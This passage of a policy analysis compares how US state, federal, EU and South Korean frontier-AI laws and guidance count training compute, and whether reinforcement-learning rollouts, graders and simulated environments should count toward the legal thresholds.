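New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds in money as well as operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary of the version signed in December 2025, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations together with $100 million in total computing costs. It also describes a test for distillation, in which a developer transfers the abilities of a large model to a smaller one. The smaller model would have counted as a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million distilling it from another frontier model, even if training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations. That test would have covered some models that learn mostly from another model's output, though someone would still have had to decide which costs to count as distillation.

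Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), including on which models it covers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting both the original training run and later changes to the model (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

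Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeats California's two sentences, including the reference to reinforcement learning. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in California, New York and Illinois "materially identical". If so, RL counts in New York as well, and all three laws leave the same doubts about rollouts, graders and environments.

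Illinois adds an annual independent audit, from 2028, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include compute records. But the audit is a weak check on whether a company has counted its compute correctly, because a company that puts its largest model at 9.6×10^25 operations will conclude that it isn't a frontier developer and won't hire an auditor.

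From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, with all the information the agency requires. The agency might use this power to ask for training compute, perhaps with rollouts and environments listed separately, but only from companies that already accept that the law covers them. From 2029, the agency must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

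The Illinois text leaves some doubt about whether a company that further trains someone else's model is a frontier developer. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations of RL on an open model whose original developer used 1.5×10^26. The modified model is over the threshold because its total includes the original run. In California the company is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person "has used, or intends to use". The Illinois definition lacks those words. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, had a clause on unaffiliated companies that modify frontier models, but legislators left it out of the final definition.

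New York's law exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. A company that changes those models' weights through RL does more than that, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover it.

Utah considered a bill with the same 10^26 threshold in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

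### Three federal measures that no longer apply

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" was in federal policy before California used it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 such operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order didn't define training or list which operations to include. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

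The Commerce Department had proposed a more detailed reporting rule in September 2024. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. That definition is broad enough to include rollouts, since generating attempts is part of how the model learns. It is less clear whether the rule would have counted the sandbox, which supplies feedback but does no learning itself. The Department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it.

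In January 2025 the Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule counted pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning, but excluded the collection and curation of training data. This exclusion made it unclear how to count RL. A developer that generates 100 attempts and keeps the best 10 could call that collecting and curating data. The stronger argument is that the attempts are part of training, because the model generates them during training. The Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody had to settle the question.

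### Federal policy and bills in late 2026

The current federal approach doesn't depend on a compute count. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, federal agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for developing that test. RL matters under this order only through its effect on what a model can do. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it a drawback that the government can widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

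The closest federal counterpart to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and counts fine-tuning and RL toward it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Its list of what counts ends with "other substantial modification", where California's has "other material modifications", but this difference is unlikely to affect an RL run because both texts mention RL separately.

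The bill could still lead to clearer rules than California's. It would let an under secretary in the Commerce Department adjust its thresholds by regulation, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an article by a policy-software company. If that power extends to how developers calculate training compute, the Department could decide whether rollouts and environments count.

The text may change before that happens. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws remain in force, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. The bill expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds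 support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, does not count operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a test of whether the computing used for training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, along with a revenue test. The bill was still in committee in late November.

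Whether a sandbox counts as part of training matters more when a threshold measures money instead of operations. The million processor cores in the earlier example add less than 0.1% to California's total. At an assumed price of three cents per core-hour, however, they would cost about $72 million over 100 days, nearly three quarters of the bill's threshold.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The draft decree applied safety duties to AI systems whose "cumulative computation used for learning" was at least 10^26 floating-point operations, as the legal publisher Chambers translates it. The Korean word for "learning" is also the usual word for training a model, so its translation here is not a good reason to count only the learner's passes. "Cumulative"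 suggests that RL compute is added to pre-training compute, but the phrase doesn't distinguish between the parts of an RL run.

The Korean threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a sandbox that does integer work would probably add little to the total, as in the EU. The law firm ZwillGen gives the threshold as operations "per second", but that measures speed and cannot describe a cumulative total.

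ZwillGen explains that the Korean safety duties apply only to a system that meets several criteria at once, including the compute threshold and one about state-of-the-art technology. An overcount is therefore less serious than in California, since a system that passes 10^26 only because its rollouts are counted could still fail another criterion. An undercount that leaves a system below the threshold takes it out of scope, as elsewhere.

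South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT sets the details. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft ministry notice that combines the compute threshold with risk-based criteria. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, refers to guidelines that the ministry issued alongside the decree. A ministry can revise such documents more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, so South Korea can settle how RL is counted more simply than California can.

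### The rules compared

In this table, "not specified" means that the compute definition has no separate rule for that item.

| Rule | Threshold | RL named? | Generated data | Environment | Official counting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk test | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Not in the threshold or the annex | Counts if not public | No specific rule | Commission guidelines of July 2025 |
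| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | None in the law; first recommendations on definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Yes, if the wording matches California's as reported | Not specified | Not specified | None in the definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | None in the definition; yearly agency reports from 2029 may recommend changes |
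| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Same as California | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Commerce Department could adjust thresholds by rule |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 floating-point operations, plus other criteria | Not in the draft decree's compute test | Not specified | Not specified | Ministry guidelines accompany the decree |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Not in the thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Yearly regulations planned |
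| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for biological models | No | Not specified | Not specified | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Commerce reporting proposal, 2024 (not finalised before the order's revocation) | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, with human feedback | Not specified | Not specified | Broad definition of training in the proposal |
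| Export rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | More than 10^26 operations | No, but later training counts | Collection and curation excluded | Not specified | Short note in the rule |

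## Should the model's own attempts count as training?

A developer could argue that only the learner trains a model, because only the learner changes its weights, and that generating attempts is ordinary use of the model. A broader view is that training includes whatever the learner needs to find better weights. The laws use compute as a proxy for capability, so the better count is the one that tracks capability more closely.

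The way reinforcement learning (RL) works favours counting the model's own attempts, called rollouts, as training. Every update changes the model, so new rollouts are needed throughout training, and in synchronous RL the next update can't start until they are ready. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which rollouts took from about 70% to over 90% of the time per training step. Their share of the operations is probably lower, because chips tend to be poorly utilised when generating text one token at a time. Even so, a count without rollouts leaves out the work that takes up most of the run.

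There is also some direct evidence that extra attempts improve a model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different numbers of attempts per problem and otherwise identical settings. The runs with more attempts produced better final models. However, the model was tiny, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of generating more attempts because they normally also give the learner more to train on.

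### A rule with two tests

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues presume that all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" in the final model counts. For unclear cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. For the learner's passes, the answer to the first is yes. For rollouts, the answer to the second is yes, because the model's current abilities determine what it attempts, and the study's annex lists RL loops among its examples. The annex also states that insight into RL for reasoning is limited and that more technical detail is needed before anyone gives definitive guidance on it.

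The European Commission's narrow definition of training compute, used for the 10^23 threshold, describes parameter updates in almost the same words as the study's rule. The study applies those words to a model's attempts (rollouts) as well as the learner's passes, which supports including rollouts in the narrow count. However, the structure of the Commission's annex suggests excluding them, and the study can't resolve the question because it does not represent the Commission's position.

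AlphaGo Zero is the study's clearest case. Its network learned to predict the improved moves its search found, so both the search and the learning count under the rule. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute. If a general-purpose model ever learned entirely this way, its developer could use 10^25 FLOP and, under that count, report about 1.8×10^22, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

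The search also made the improvement possible by finding better moves than the network could suggest by itself, which the network then learned to imitate. Generating those moves is therefore hard to describe as ordinary use of a finished model.

Erben and colleagues add that the positions' value depended on the network's state at the time, and that the positions would be much less useful for training a different model. This part of the argument is weaker. Another network can also learn from a strong game of Go, so the data's reusability is a matter of degree.

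### Tülu 405B and reusable data

The study's other case, AllenAI's Tülu 405B, shows how much the compute count depends on reuse. AllenAI trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. Training started from a reference model, a copy that had already finished pre-training and fine-tuning. The reference model and a pool of other models wrote the answers, and AllenAI paired them by rating. The reference model then calculated its probability for each answer, and the model being trained used those probabilities as a baseline.

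Erben and colleagues count the learner's passes at 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the reference model's passes over the pairs at 2 FLOP. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is about 5×10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4×10^25 for the whole model. The average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The stage's share of compute is far below the study's proposed 20% threshold, under which developers could skip detailed tracking.

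The study leaves out the compute used to write the answers, even those the reference model wrote itself. It classes the answers as reusable synthetic data because another developer could train on them. If the reference model had written 100 tokens for every token in the final pairs, counting them would add only about 1.2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of the total. The same choice matters much more in a large RL run.

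The study accepts that calculating the probabilities doesn't directly contribute to parameter updates and that a developer can do it in advance and store the results. It still counts the calculation as training, because the probabilities are useless for training any other model. So it decides this case by whether someone else could use the output, which is not one of the two tests.

This is a problem for RL because a rollout may be both model-dependent and reusable. When a model repairs a faulty program, its current abilities determine what it writes, so the rollout meets the second test. Yet a correct repair could also go into a data set for any other model, and the study excludes synthetic data for that reason.

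Suppose a developer has a model write a million repairs, keeps the ones that pass their tests, and trains on them. Doing this once looks like synthetic data generation, but repeating it with the updated model after every small batch is RL. A rule that counts only one of these needs to set the number of rounds that separates them, or developers can lower their compute totals by working in larger rounds.

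The study's annex contains a better test, though it doesn't apply it to this problem. The test excludes computation that a developer could perform at any point without affecting the outcome of training. That would exclude the first million repairs, which could have been stored for a year without changing what the model learned from them, but not the second million, which the model could produce only after learning from the first. Every round after the first therefore counts, however large the rounds are, and so does nearly all of an ordinary RL run.

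### Old, borrowed and discarded attempts

Developers often train on the same attempts more than once, and the model changes in between. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a training loop that holds the model's parameters fixed while it collects a batch. The loop stores each action with its reward and its probability under those parameters. Calculating how much the model has since changed requires that probability, so each record remains tied to the version of the model that produced it.

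An attempt should still count after the model has changed, although "current model state", read literally, might exclude it. The developer has already spent the compute, and the attempt depended on the current model when the model made it. The sensible approach is to count generation once and to count every learner pass. If the learner makes four passes over every rollout, the total is 26 FLOP per parameter per token, of which generation accounts for 2.

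But if the developer stores the rollouts and uses them a year later to train a new model, they are an ordinary data set for that model. Under the study's approach, the compute that generated them would not count towards the new model. Under the European Commission's rule for non-public data, that compute could count towards both the old model and the new one.

The study usually does not count attempts by another model. If a stronger model writes a thousand solutions before training starts, they are reusable data. But if the stronger model assesses the learner's own attempts token by token, its output depends on what the learner has just written, so the computation should count under the second test. The study counts a teacher model's passes when they supply detailed probabilities for the learner to match, but it lists distillation as a question that needs further work.

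Some methods mix the two kinds of attempt. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes altering a model's responses during rollouts and discarding any altered response that the model would have been too unlikely to produce itself. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the success rate on a navigation task barely changed when the filter rejected every altered response. It improved most with a moderately strict filter, and less when the filter accepted them all. The alterations helped, even though the model would not have produced those responses unaided.

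The study's rule supports counting at least the filtering, because the filter compares each response with the model's current predictions. The study similarly treats active learning as model-dependent, because the developer keeps choosing data to suit the model's current performance. Whether the compute used to make an alteration also counts should depend on whether the alteration responded to the model's own attempt or came from a stock of ready-made answers.

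Discarded attempts are harder to fit into the study's framework. Its annex excludes outputs that never enter a calculation affecting the final model's weights. In the Commission's example, 10 of 100 samples are kept. If the model has 10 billion active parameters and each sample is 1,000 tokens long, generation and one training pass total about 8×10^14 FLOP under a literal reading of the study's exclusion, and 2.6×10^15 under the Commission's rule.

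But many attempts that seem wasted do affect the weights. If the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with its group's average, a failed attempt lowers the average and raises the relative scores of the successful ones, even when the algorithm never trains on the failed text. *Learning When to Think* gives another example, in which the model works through a whole chain of internal refinements and acts on only one, but the others can still help train its estimates of future reward. The exclusion should therefore cover only attempts that had no influence on selection, scoring or learning, and a successful RL run may have few of those.

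Erben and colleagues also object that rejection rates vary. One developer may generate 10 answers to get a good one, and another may generate 100, so identical training examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. This is a good reason not to assume a standard amount of compute per example, but a developer that counts all the tokens it generates doesn't need that assumption.

#### The grader's forward passes

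A grader's score for a fresh attempt depends on the model's current state, so running the grader meets the second test. According to the study, when a preference model is frozen and only used for inference, its inference compute should count but its training compute should not. The ratings in the Tülu case are an exception because they belong to a reusable set of rated answers.

If the grader learns alongside the main model, the study's approach would count the training of both. Its example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images or other data while a second learns to tell them from real examples, and each improves because the other does. By analogy, a developer that keeps retraining its reward model on the main model's latest attempts should count that training too, although the Commission exempts it.

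### Where the Commission departs from the study

The experts behind the study also gave the Commission input on its guidelines, but the two texts use different criteria for synthetic data. The study's criterion is whether another developer could reuse the data, while the Commission's is whether the public can access it.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that the learner trains on | Counts | Counts if the data is not public |
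| Reusable text that the model writes before training | Excluded | Counts if the data is not public |
| Discarded attempts | Excluded if they never affect an update | Counts if the learner trains on others from the same non-public batch |
| Running a frozen grader on new attempts | Counts | No specific rule |
| Training a grader that learns alongside the model | Counts if each depends on the other | Need not count |

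The study favors excluding reusable data because such data resembles human-written text, auditors would struggle to find it in a large collection, and a developer that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. The Commission's rule is especially awkward for the buyer, who may not know how much compute the seller used. But the study acknowledges that excluding this data conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which names synthetic data generation as an activity that counts.

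These reasons are weaker in RL. A developer can't buy the attempts of a model that doesn't exist yet, and it knows where each attempt came from. The Commission's rule is also easier to apply to a training loop, because it doesn't require judging how useful an attempt would be to someone else.

### Can developers trace the compute?

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. It argues that there is "no direct connection" between the compute used to generate such data and the data used in a large pre-training run. Developers are unlikely to include an entire generated data set in the final mixture, and the paper considers it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the part they include.

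This objection is serious for pre-training. Several teams may have generated data over several years for different purposes, and later filters may have kept a few per cent of each set. The Commission's rule removes part of the problem, because a developer that has to count discarded data needn't work out how much compute went into the portion it kept. But if one data set is used to train five models, the guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute among them, and records from earlier years may not exist.

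The objection is much weaker for RL because the developer's own software requests the attempts, sends them to the grader and passes a selection to the learner within one loop. The stored records in *Learning When to Think* already connect each action to its reward and to the model that took it. To estimate rollout compute, a developer needs only the number of tokens each version of the model processed and wrote, and that version's number of active parameters. The count must include attempts that the software cut short or threw away, so a log of the final training batches is not enough.

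The training logs in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares several RL methods, record cumulative FLOP for updates but leave out generation. This learner-only count suits a comparison of how efficiently methods use their updates, but a developer that logs compute this way may have a precise figure that is much too low for the EU's cumulative count. Adding a second counter for rollouts would be a modest engineering task compared with reconstructing the history of a pre-training data set.

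The position paper calls training compute "readily trackable", since providers need the figure for other duties such as estimating energy use. This is consistent with its point about old synthetic data, but it makes it harder to argue that rollouts in a current training run can't be measured.

### The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief recommends counting all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision. It excludes calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, as well as discarded versions and branches of a model. It doesn't mention RL, rollouts or synthetic data.

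The omission is understandable for 2024. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. It also says that synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning can now use a lot of compute, and that regulatory frameworks often don't account for them.

The reasons behind the brief's exclusions still offer some guidance. The brief excludes repeated calculations because they add nothing to the model's capability, whereas rollouts do add to it. It excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That reason wouldn't exclude rollouts that the learner trains on, but it might exclude discarded rollouts, so the brief could support a lower total than the Commission's.

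The brief also treats separately trained models, such as a chat model and a safety filter, as separate even when a company uses them together. This is a weak basis for leaving a grader out of the count, because the brief is describing products that combine several models, while a grader's scores shape the weights of the model being trained.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers a formula based on the model's architecture because it is usually more precise than a count of chip-days. That preference is risky for RL because the standard formula, 6PD, omits generation. The Forum's brief also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small parts of the network's arithmetic, but a developer could try to apply the allowance to rollouts. If RL consists only of rollouts and learning, and the learner trains once on every generated token, leaving out generation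 changes the total by less than 5% as long as RL is less than 20% of all training compute. If the developer discards nine tokens in ten, RL has to be less than about 6.5% of training compute.

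## Should running the simulated environment count?

If generating the model's own attempts counts as training, a developer also has to decide whether to count running the environment that responds to them. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment may be a compiler or a second language model, which are very different kinds of computation. The case for counting the environment is strong if it is a neural network, weak if it is ordinary software, and in between if it is a physics simulator.

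### What environments run on

Code sandboxes, browsers and most games run on ordinary processors. When DeepSeek trained R1 on programming problems, a compiler ran the model's answers against test cases. In a browser environment, the model clicks or types, the browser runs the page's code, and the model receives the new page as text or a screenshot. Most of the environment's work is comparing, copying and moving data, with few floating-point operations. Its output depends on what the model does, but not directly on the model's weights, so a compiler returns the same error message for a faulty program whichever model wrote it.

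Games with an opponent are harder to classify. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned a team video game mostly by playing against itself. The game engine was ordinary software. The opponent was an earlier version of the model in about 20% of games and the model in training in the rest, where its forward passes are hard to tell apart from rollouts.

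Physics simulators used to run on ordinary processors too. Isaac Gym, which Nvidia released in 2021 and later succeeded with Isaac Lab, moved the simulation onto GPUs, where thousands of simulated robots can run alongside the model's training. The simulator calculates forces, contacts and movements over very short time steps, mostly in floating-point numbers, and may also draw what a robot's camera would see. As with a compiler, the results depend on the model's actions, but the rules are the same for every model. A model that can only move a robot isn't general-purpose, so these simulators matter for the compute thresholds only when a developer uses them to train a broader model.

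A learned world model replaces the physics with a neural network that predicts what happens next. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an interactive scene frame by frame from a text prompt and the user's actions. For Dreamer 4, also from 2025, researchers trained a world model on recordings of Minecraft gameplay and then used RL to train an agent inside that model. World models do the same matrix multiplications as other large neural networks, on the same kinds of chips. If the developer keeps retraining the world model on the agent's latest experience, the world model's output also depends on the agent's earlier weights.

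Language models can simulate users, tools or whole websites. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described how it made training examples for its model Kimi K2 with simulated users and a simulator that responded to the model's tool calls. DreamGym, a framework from the same year, trains agents with a language model that describes in text what a website would show after each action. A developer may run the simulating model on its own chips or pay another company to run it. Each simulated reply depends on what the model in training has just written.

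### Building, training and running an environment

A developer can spend money or compute on an environment in three ways: building it, training any neural network inside it, and running it while the main model learns.

IEEE Spectrum reports that AI labs are investing billions in building RL environments. According to Epoch AI, the hard parts are coordinating a growing number of task writers and checking the quality of their work. A threshold measured in operations doesn't measure this spending or labour.

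Building an environment uses some compute if a language model writes the tasks. If the main model then trains on those tasks, the forward passes used to write them probably count under the European Commission's rule for non-public synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would not count these forward passes, because they class the set of prompts in the Tülu case as reusable data.

#### Training a model that serves as the environment

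The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models "such as value functions or reward models". World models aren't mentioned, but "such as" indicates that the list is not exhaustive, and a world model has a similar role because it helps train the agent but none of its weights are part of the agent.

This reading also fits the rest of the annex. A developer must count the training that produced any weights it merges or starts from, but not the training of a parent model used in distillation. So the training of a separate world model probably doesn't count toward the agent's total. If the developer turns the world model into the agent, for example by adding layers that choose actions, the earlier training counts.

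Erben and colleagues would reach the same result as the Commission for a frozen world model, but not for one that learns from the agent's experience while the agent learns from the world model's predictions. They count the training of both the agent and the world model in that case, while the Commission's exemption makes no exception for it.

There is a good practical reason to exempt this training. Erben and colleagues think it would be exceptionally difficult, even with full access to a developer's records, to tell how much the compute used to train an auxiliary model improved the data it produced. One world model may also help train dozens of agents, and counting all of its training compute for each agent would exaggerate the total.

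But under the exemption, a developer could spend 8×10^24 FLOP on training a world model and 3×10^24 on training a general-purpose agent inside it. Each model would stay below the EU's 10^25 threshold, although the agent may have acquired much of the world model's knowledge. The exemption for parent models in distillation has the same weakness.

### How the rules apply to a running environment

The EU's cumulative count, California's wording and the study's two tests lead to different answers. A computation meets the study's first test if it directly updates the final model's weights, which running an environment normally doesn't do. A differentiable simulator is an exception because it lets the learner trace how a small change in its weights affects the simulated events and, through them, the final score. The simulator's calculations are then part of the backward pass, so they arguably meet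 the first test. The table covers the ordinary case and includes the second test, which concerns inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| What runs | EU cumulative count | California SB 53 | Erben and colleagues' second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, browser or game engine | Contributes, but adds few floating-point operations | Probably doesn't count | Met |
| Physics simulator on GPUs | Probably counts under the general rule | Unclear | Met |
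| Learned world model | Probably counts | Probably counts | Met |
| Language model as user, tool or website | Probably counts | Probably counts | Met |
| Neural network that generates scenes or pages before training | Counts if the output isn't public | Unclear | Not met |

On a literal reading, every environment that reacts to the model meets the second test. Dependence through the model's behaviour seems to be enough, because the study's examples include active learning, in which a developer chooses data according to the model's current performance. A narrower reading, covering only outputs that depend on the model's weights and not those that depend on its actions, would exclude compilers and most simulators.

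Erben and colleagues may not have intended to count a compiler. They write that the bar for including a technique should be high and that the count should focus on significant uses of compute. The developer of an ordinary code sandbox could therefore accept that the sandbox meets the test and still rely on the study's allowance for small components.

When the computation happens matters under the study's rule but much less under the Commission's. If a language model writes 10,000 imitation shop pages before training starts, another developer could use the same pages, so the study excludes that compute. If the model instead writes each page in response to the agent's last click, the study includes the compute. The Commission's rule for non-public data would probably count the compute in both cases.

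A developer could object that the rule covers only data the model is "trained on", since in many multi-turn set-ups the learner adjusts the probability of the model's own words and doesn't train the model to imitate the simulated customer. The objection is weak because the learner still processes the customer's words in every pass, and the Commission's general rule requires only that the compute contributed to the model's capabilities.

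The EU's narrow count, used for the 10^23 threshold, is less likely to include environments than rollouts, because running an environment is a step further from updating the model's weights. If the count excludes rollouts, it must also exclude environments, even those that are large neural networks.

### How researchers have treated it

No regulator or standards body appears to have issued a rule that addresses environment simulation by name. The Commission's annex on training compute doesn't mention simulators, and neither do the classification rules or the measurement annex in Erben and colleagues' study.

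Some researchers have said explicitly whether their compute estimates include running the environment. OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five used about 770 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7×10^22 FLOP, counting only the GPUs that updated the model. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that this is a fairly small part of the whole budget. The estimate leaves out the GPUs that generated the model's moves and the CPUs that ran the games, each of which cost about as much as the GPUs it includes. OpenAI used this method to make its figure comparable with earlier ones.

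*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) compares a learning system called Monty with standard image-recognition networks. It explicitly excludes the FLOP used to run Habitat, a simulator of three-dimensional scenes, treating them as overhead for acquiring data. This is reasonable for comparing how efficiently two systems learn from visual data, but less helpful for a law based on how much computing went into a model.

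Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, first ignore the environment and then add it back. They express its cost as a number of parameters, N_e, which is the size of a model that would cost as much to run per interaction. For a model with N parameters that has E interactions with the environment, the total cost is then proportional to

(N + N_e) × E

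If the environment uses as much compute per interaction as the model, N_e equals N and the total doubles. The researchers didn't measure N_e for their games, but illustrated the formula with a hypothetical value of 100,000 parameters.

Recent work on language models tends to leave the environment out without discussing it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the RL compute used to generate rollouts, run a reference model over them and update the model. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) estimates only GPU operations and notes that this leaves out work done on CPUs. Both use their estimates to compare training methods, so their choices aren't good evidence of what a law should count. But a developer that counts the same way for legal reporting will leave out a code sandbox, and possibly a simulated user.

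### The case for leaving environments out

#### A simulator is reusable

Developers use the same simulator for many models, much as they reuse a data set. Since the study excludes reusable data, one could argue that it should exclude simulators too.

This is a good argument for not counting the work of building the environment, but it doesn't justify leaving out the compute used to run it. A developer can copy a finished data set with almost no compute, but has to run a simulator again for each new model. OpenAI later trained a second Dota 2 model, called Rerun, from scratch. The game already existed, but the new model still had to play its own matches, which OpenAI ran on 51,200 processors.

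The argument is stronger when the developer can store the environment's replies. A sandbox may keep the result of a common command, and a browser environment may serve saved copies of real pages. These results are reusable in the ordinary sense, and returning them takes almost no compute anyway. The developer can rarely reuse a simulated customer's answers, because each conversation takes a different course.

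#### The operations aren't comparable

Most of the evidence linking training compute to capability is based on operations inside neural networks. Nobody has shown that a million operations in a compiler add as much to a model's capabilities as a million in the model.

This objection is convincing for a compiler or a browser. A slow compiler might perform ten times as many operations as a fast one and return the same error message, and the model would learn the same thing from it. Counting those operations would make a developer's legal duties depend partly on the compiler's efficiency.

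This argument also applies in part to physics simulators, even though they use floating-point numbers. Halving the length of each time step roughly doubles the calculations. If the original steps were already accurate enough, the model learns nothing more from the finer simulation. If they were too coarse, the extra calculations may teach it skills that work better on a real robot. So a physics simulator's compute can affect capability, but it is less closely tied to capability than the compute used in the model's own passes.

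Hilton and colleagues' formula converts any environment into an equivalent number of parameters based on cost. The conversion helps a developer plan a budget, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show that a dollar spent on simulation improves the model as much as a dollar spent on learning.

The objection fails when a world model or language model simulates the environment. These models perform the same operations as the model in training, often on the same type of chip, and the standard rule of about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token also works for a language model playing a customer. A larger or better-trained language model may also give more realistic replies, so its compute plausibly affects what the model in training learns.

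#### Tracking is a burden

Counting operations in ordinary software is laborious. *Thousand-Brains Systems* measured Monty with a custom library that intercepts numerical operations, with special handling for some it would otherwise have missed. Even then, the count covered the system being studied but not the simulator. A developer with thousands of different sandboxes would have a much harder job, and the sandboxes' operations would probably be a tiny part of the total.

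Developers can easily count the compute used by a language model on their own machines, because they know the model's size and can log the number of input and output tokens. The calculation is the same as for rollouts, with a different parameter count.

Compute is harder to measure when another company runs the model. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a similar problem with a helper model that scores rollouts in progress so that a controller can stop some early. The researchers could recover the number of tokens the helper processed, but its parameter count is undisclosed, so they couldn't measure its compute and reported a range. A developer that rents a simulated customer could do the same. The uncertainty would fit within the EU's 30% margin of error if the customer accounts for a small share of the total compute, but with a large share the developer would need the supplier's help.

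The burden is therefore heaviest for compilers and browsers, where the other arguments for exclusion are also strongest, and lightest for neural networks that the developer runs itself. This supports different rules for the two groups rather than excluding all environments.

### The case for counting them

#### The replies shape this model's training

An environment responds to a particular attempt by a particular model, and the training algorithm uses that response to change the model's weights. Without the response there may be nothing to learn from, since an agent can't learn to recover from an error message it never receives.

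This is true of every environment that reacts to the model, so the argument applies too broadly. If an agent searches the live web during training, the search company's servers also produce replies for this model in this run. Few people would want to add that computing to the model's total, and the developer couldn't find out how much there was. A human tester who plays the customer also produces such replies, but without any measurable FLOP.

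So contribution alone is a poor test of which computation to count. The Commission's general rule has this problem if a developer takes it literally, so it needs a further limit. A limit based on the kind of computation would be sensible.

#### A neural environment can absorb compute

If environments don't count, a developer can lower its compute total by moving work from the model into the environment. This is quite possible when the environment includes another neural network, but not when it is just a compiler, which can't do the model's work.

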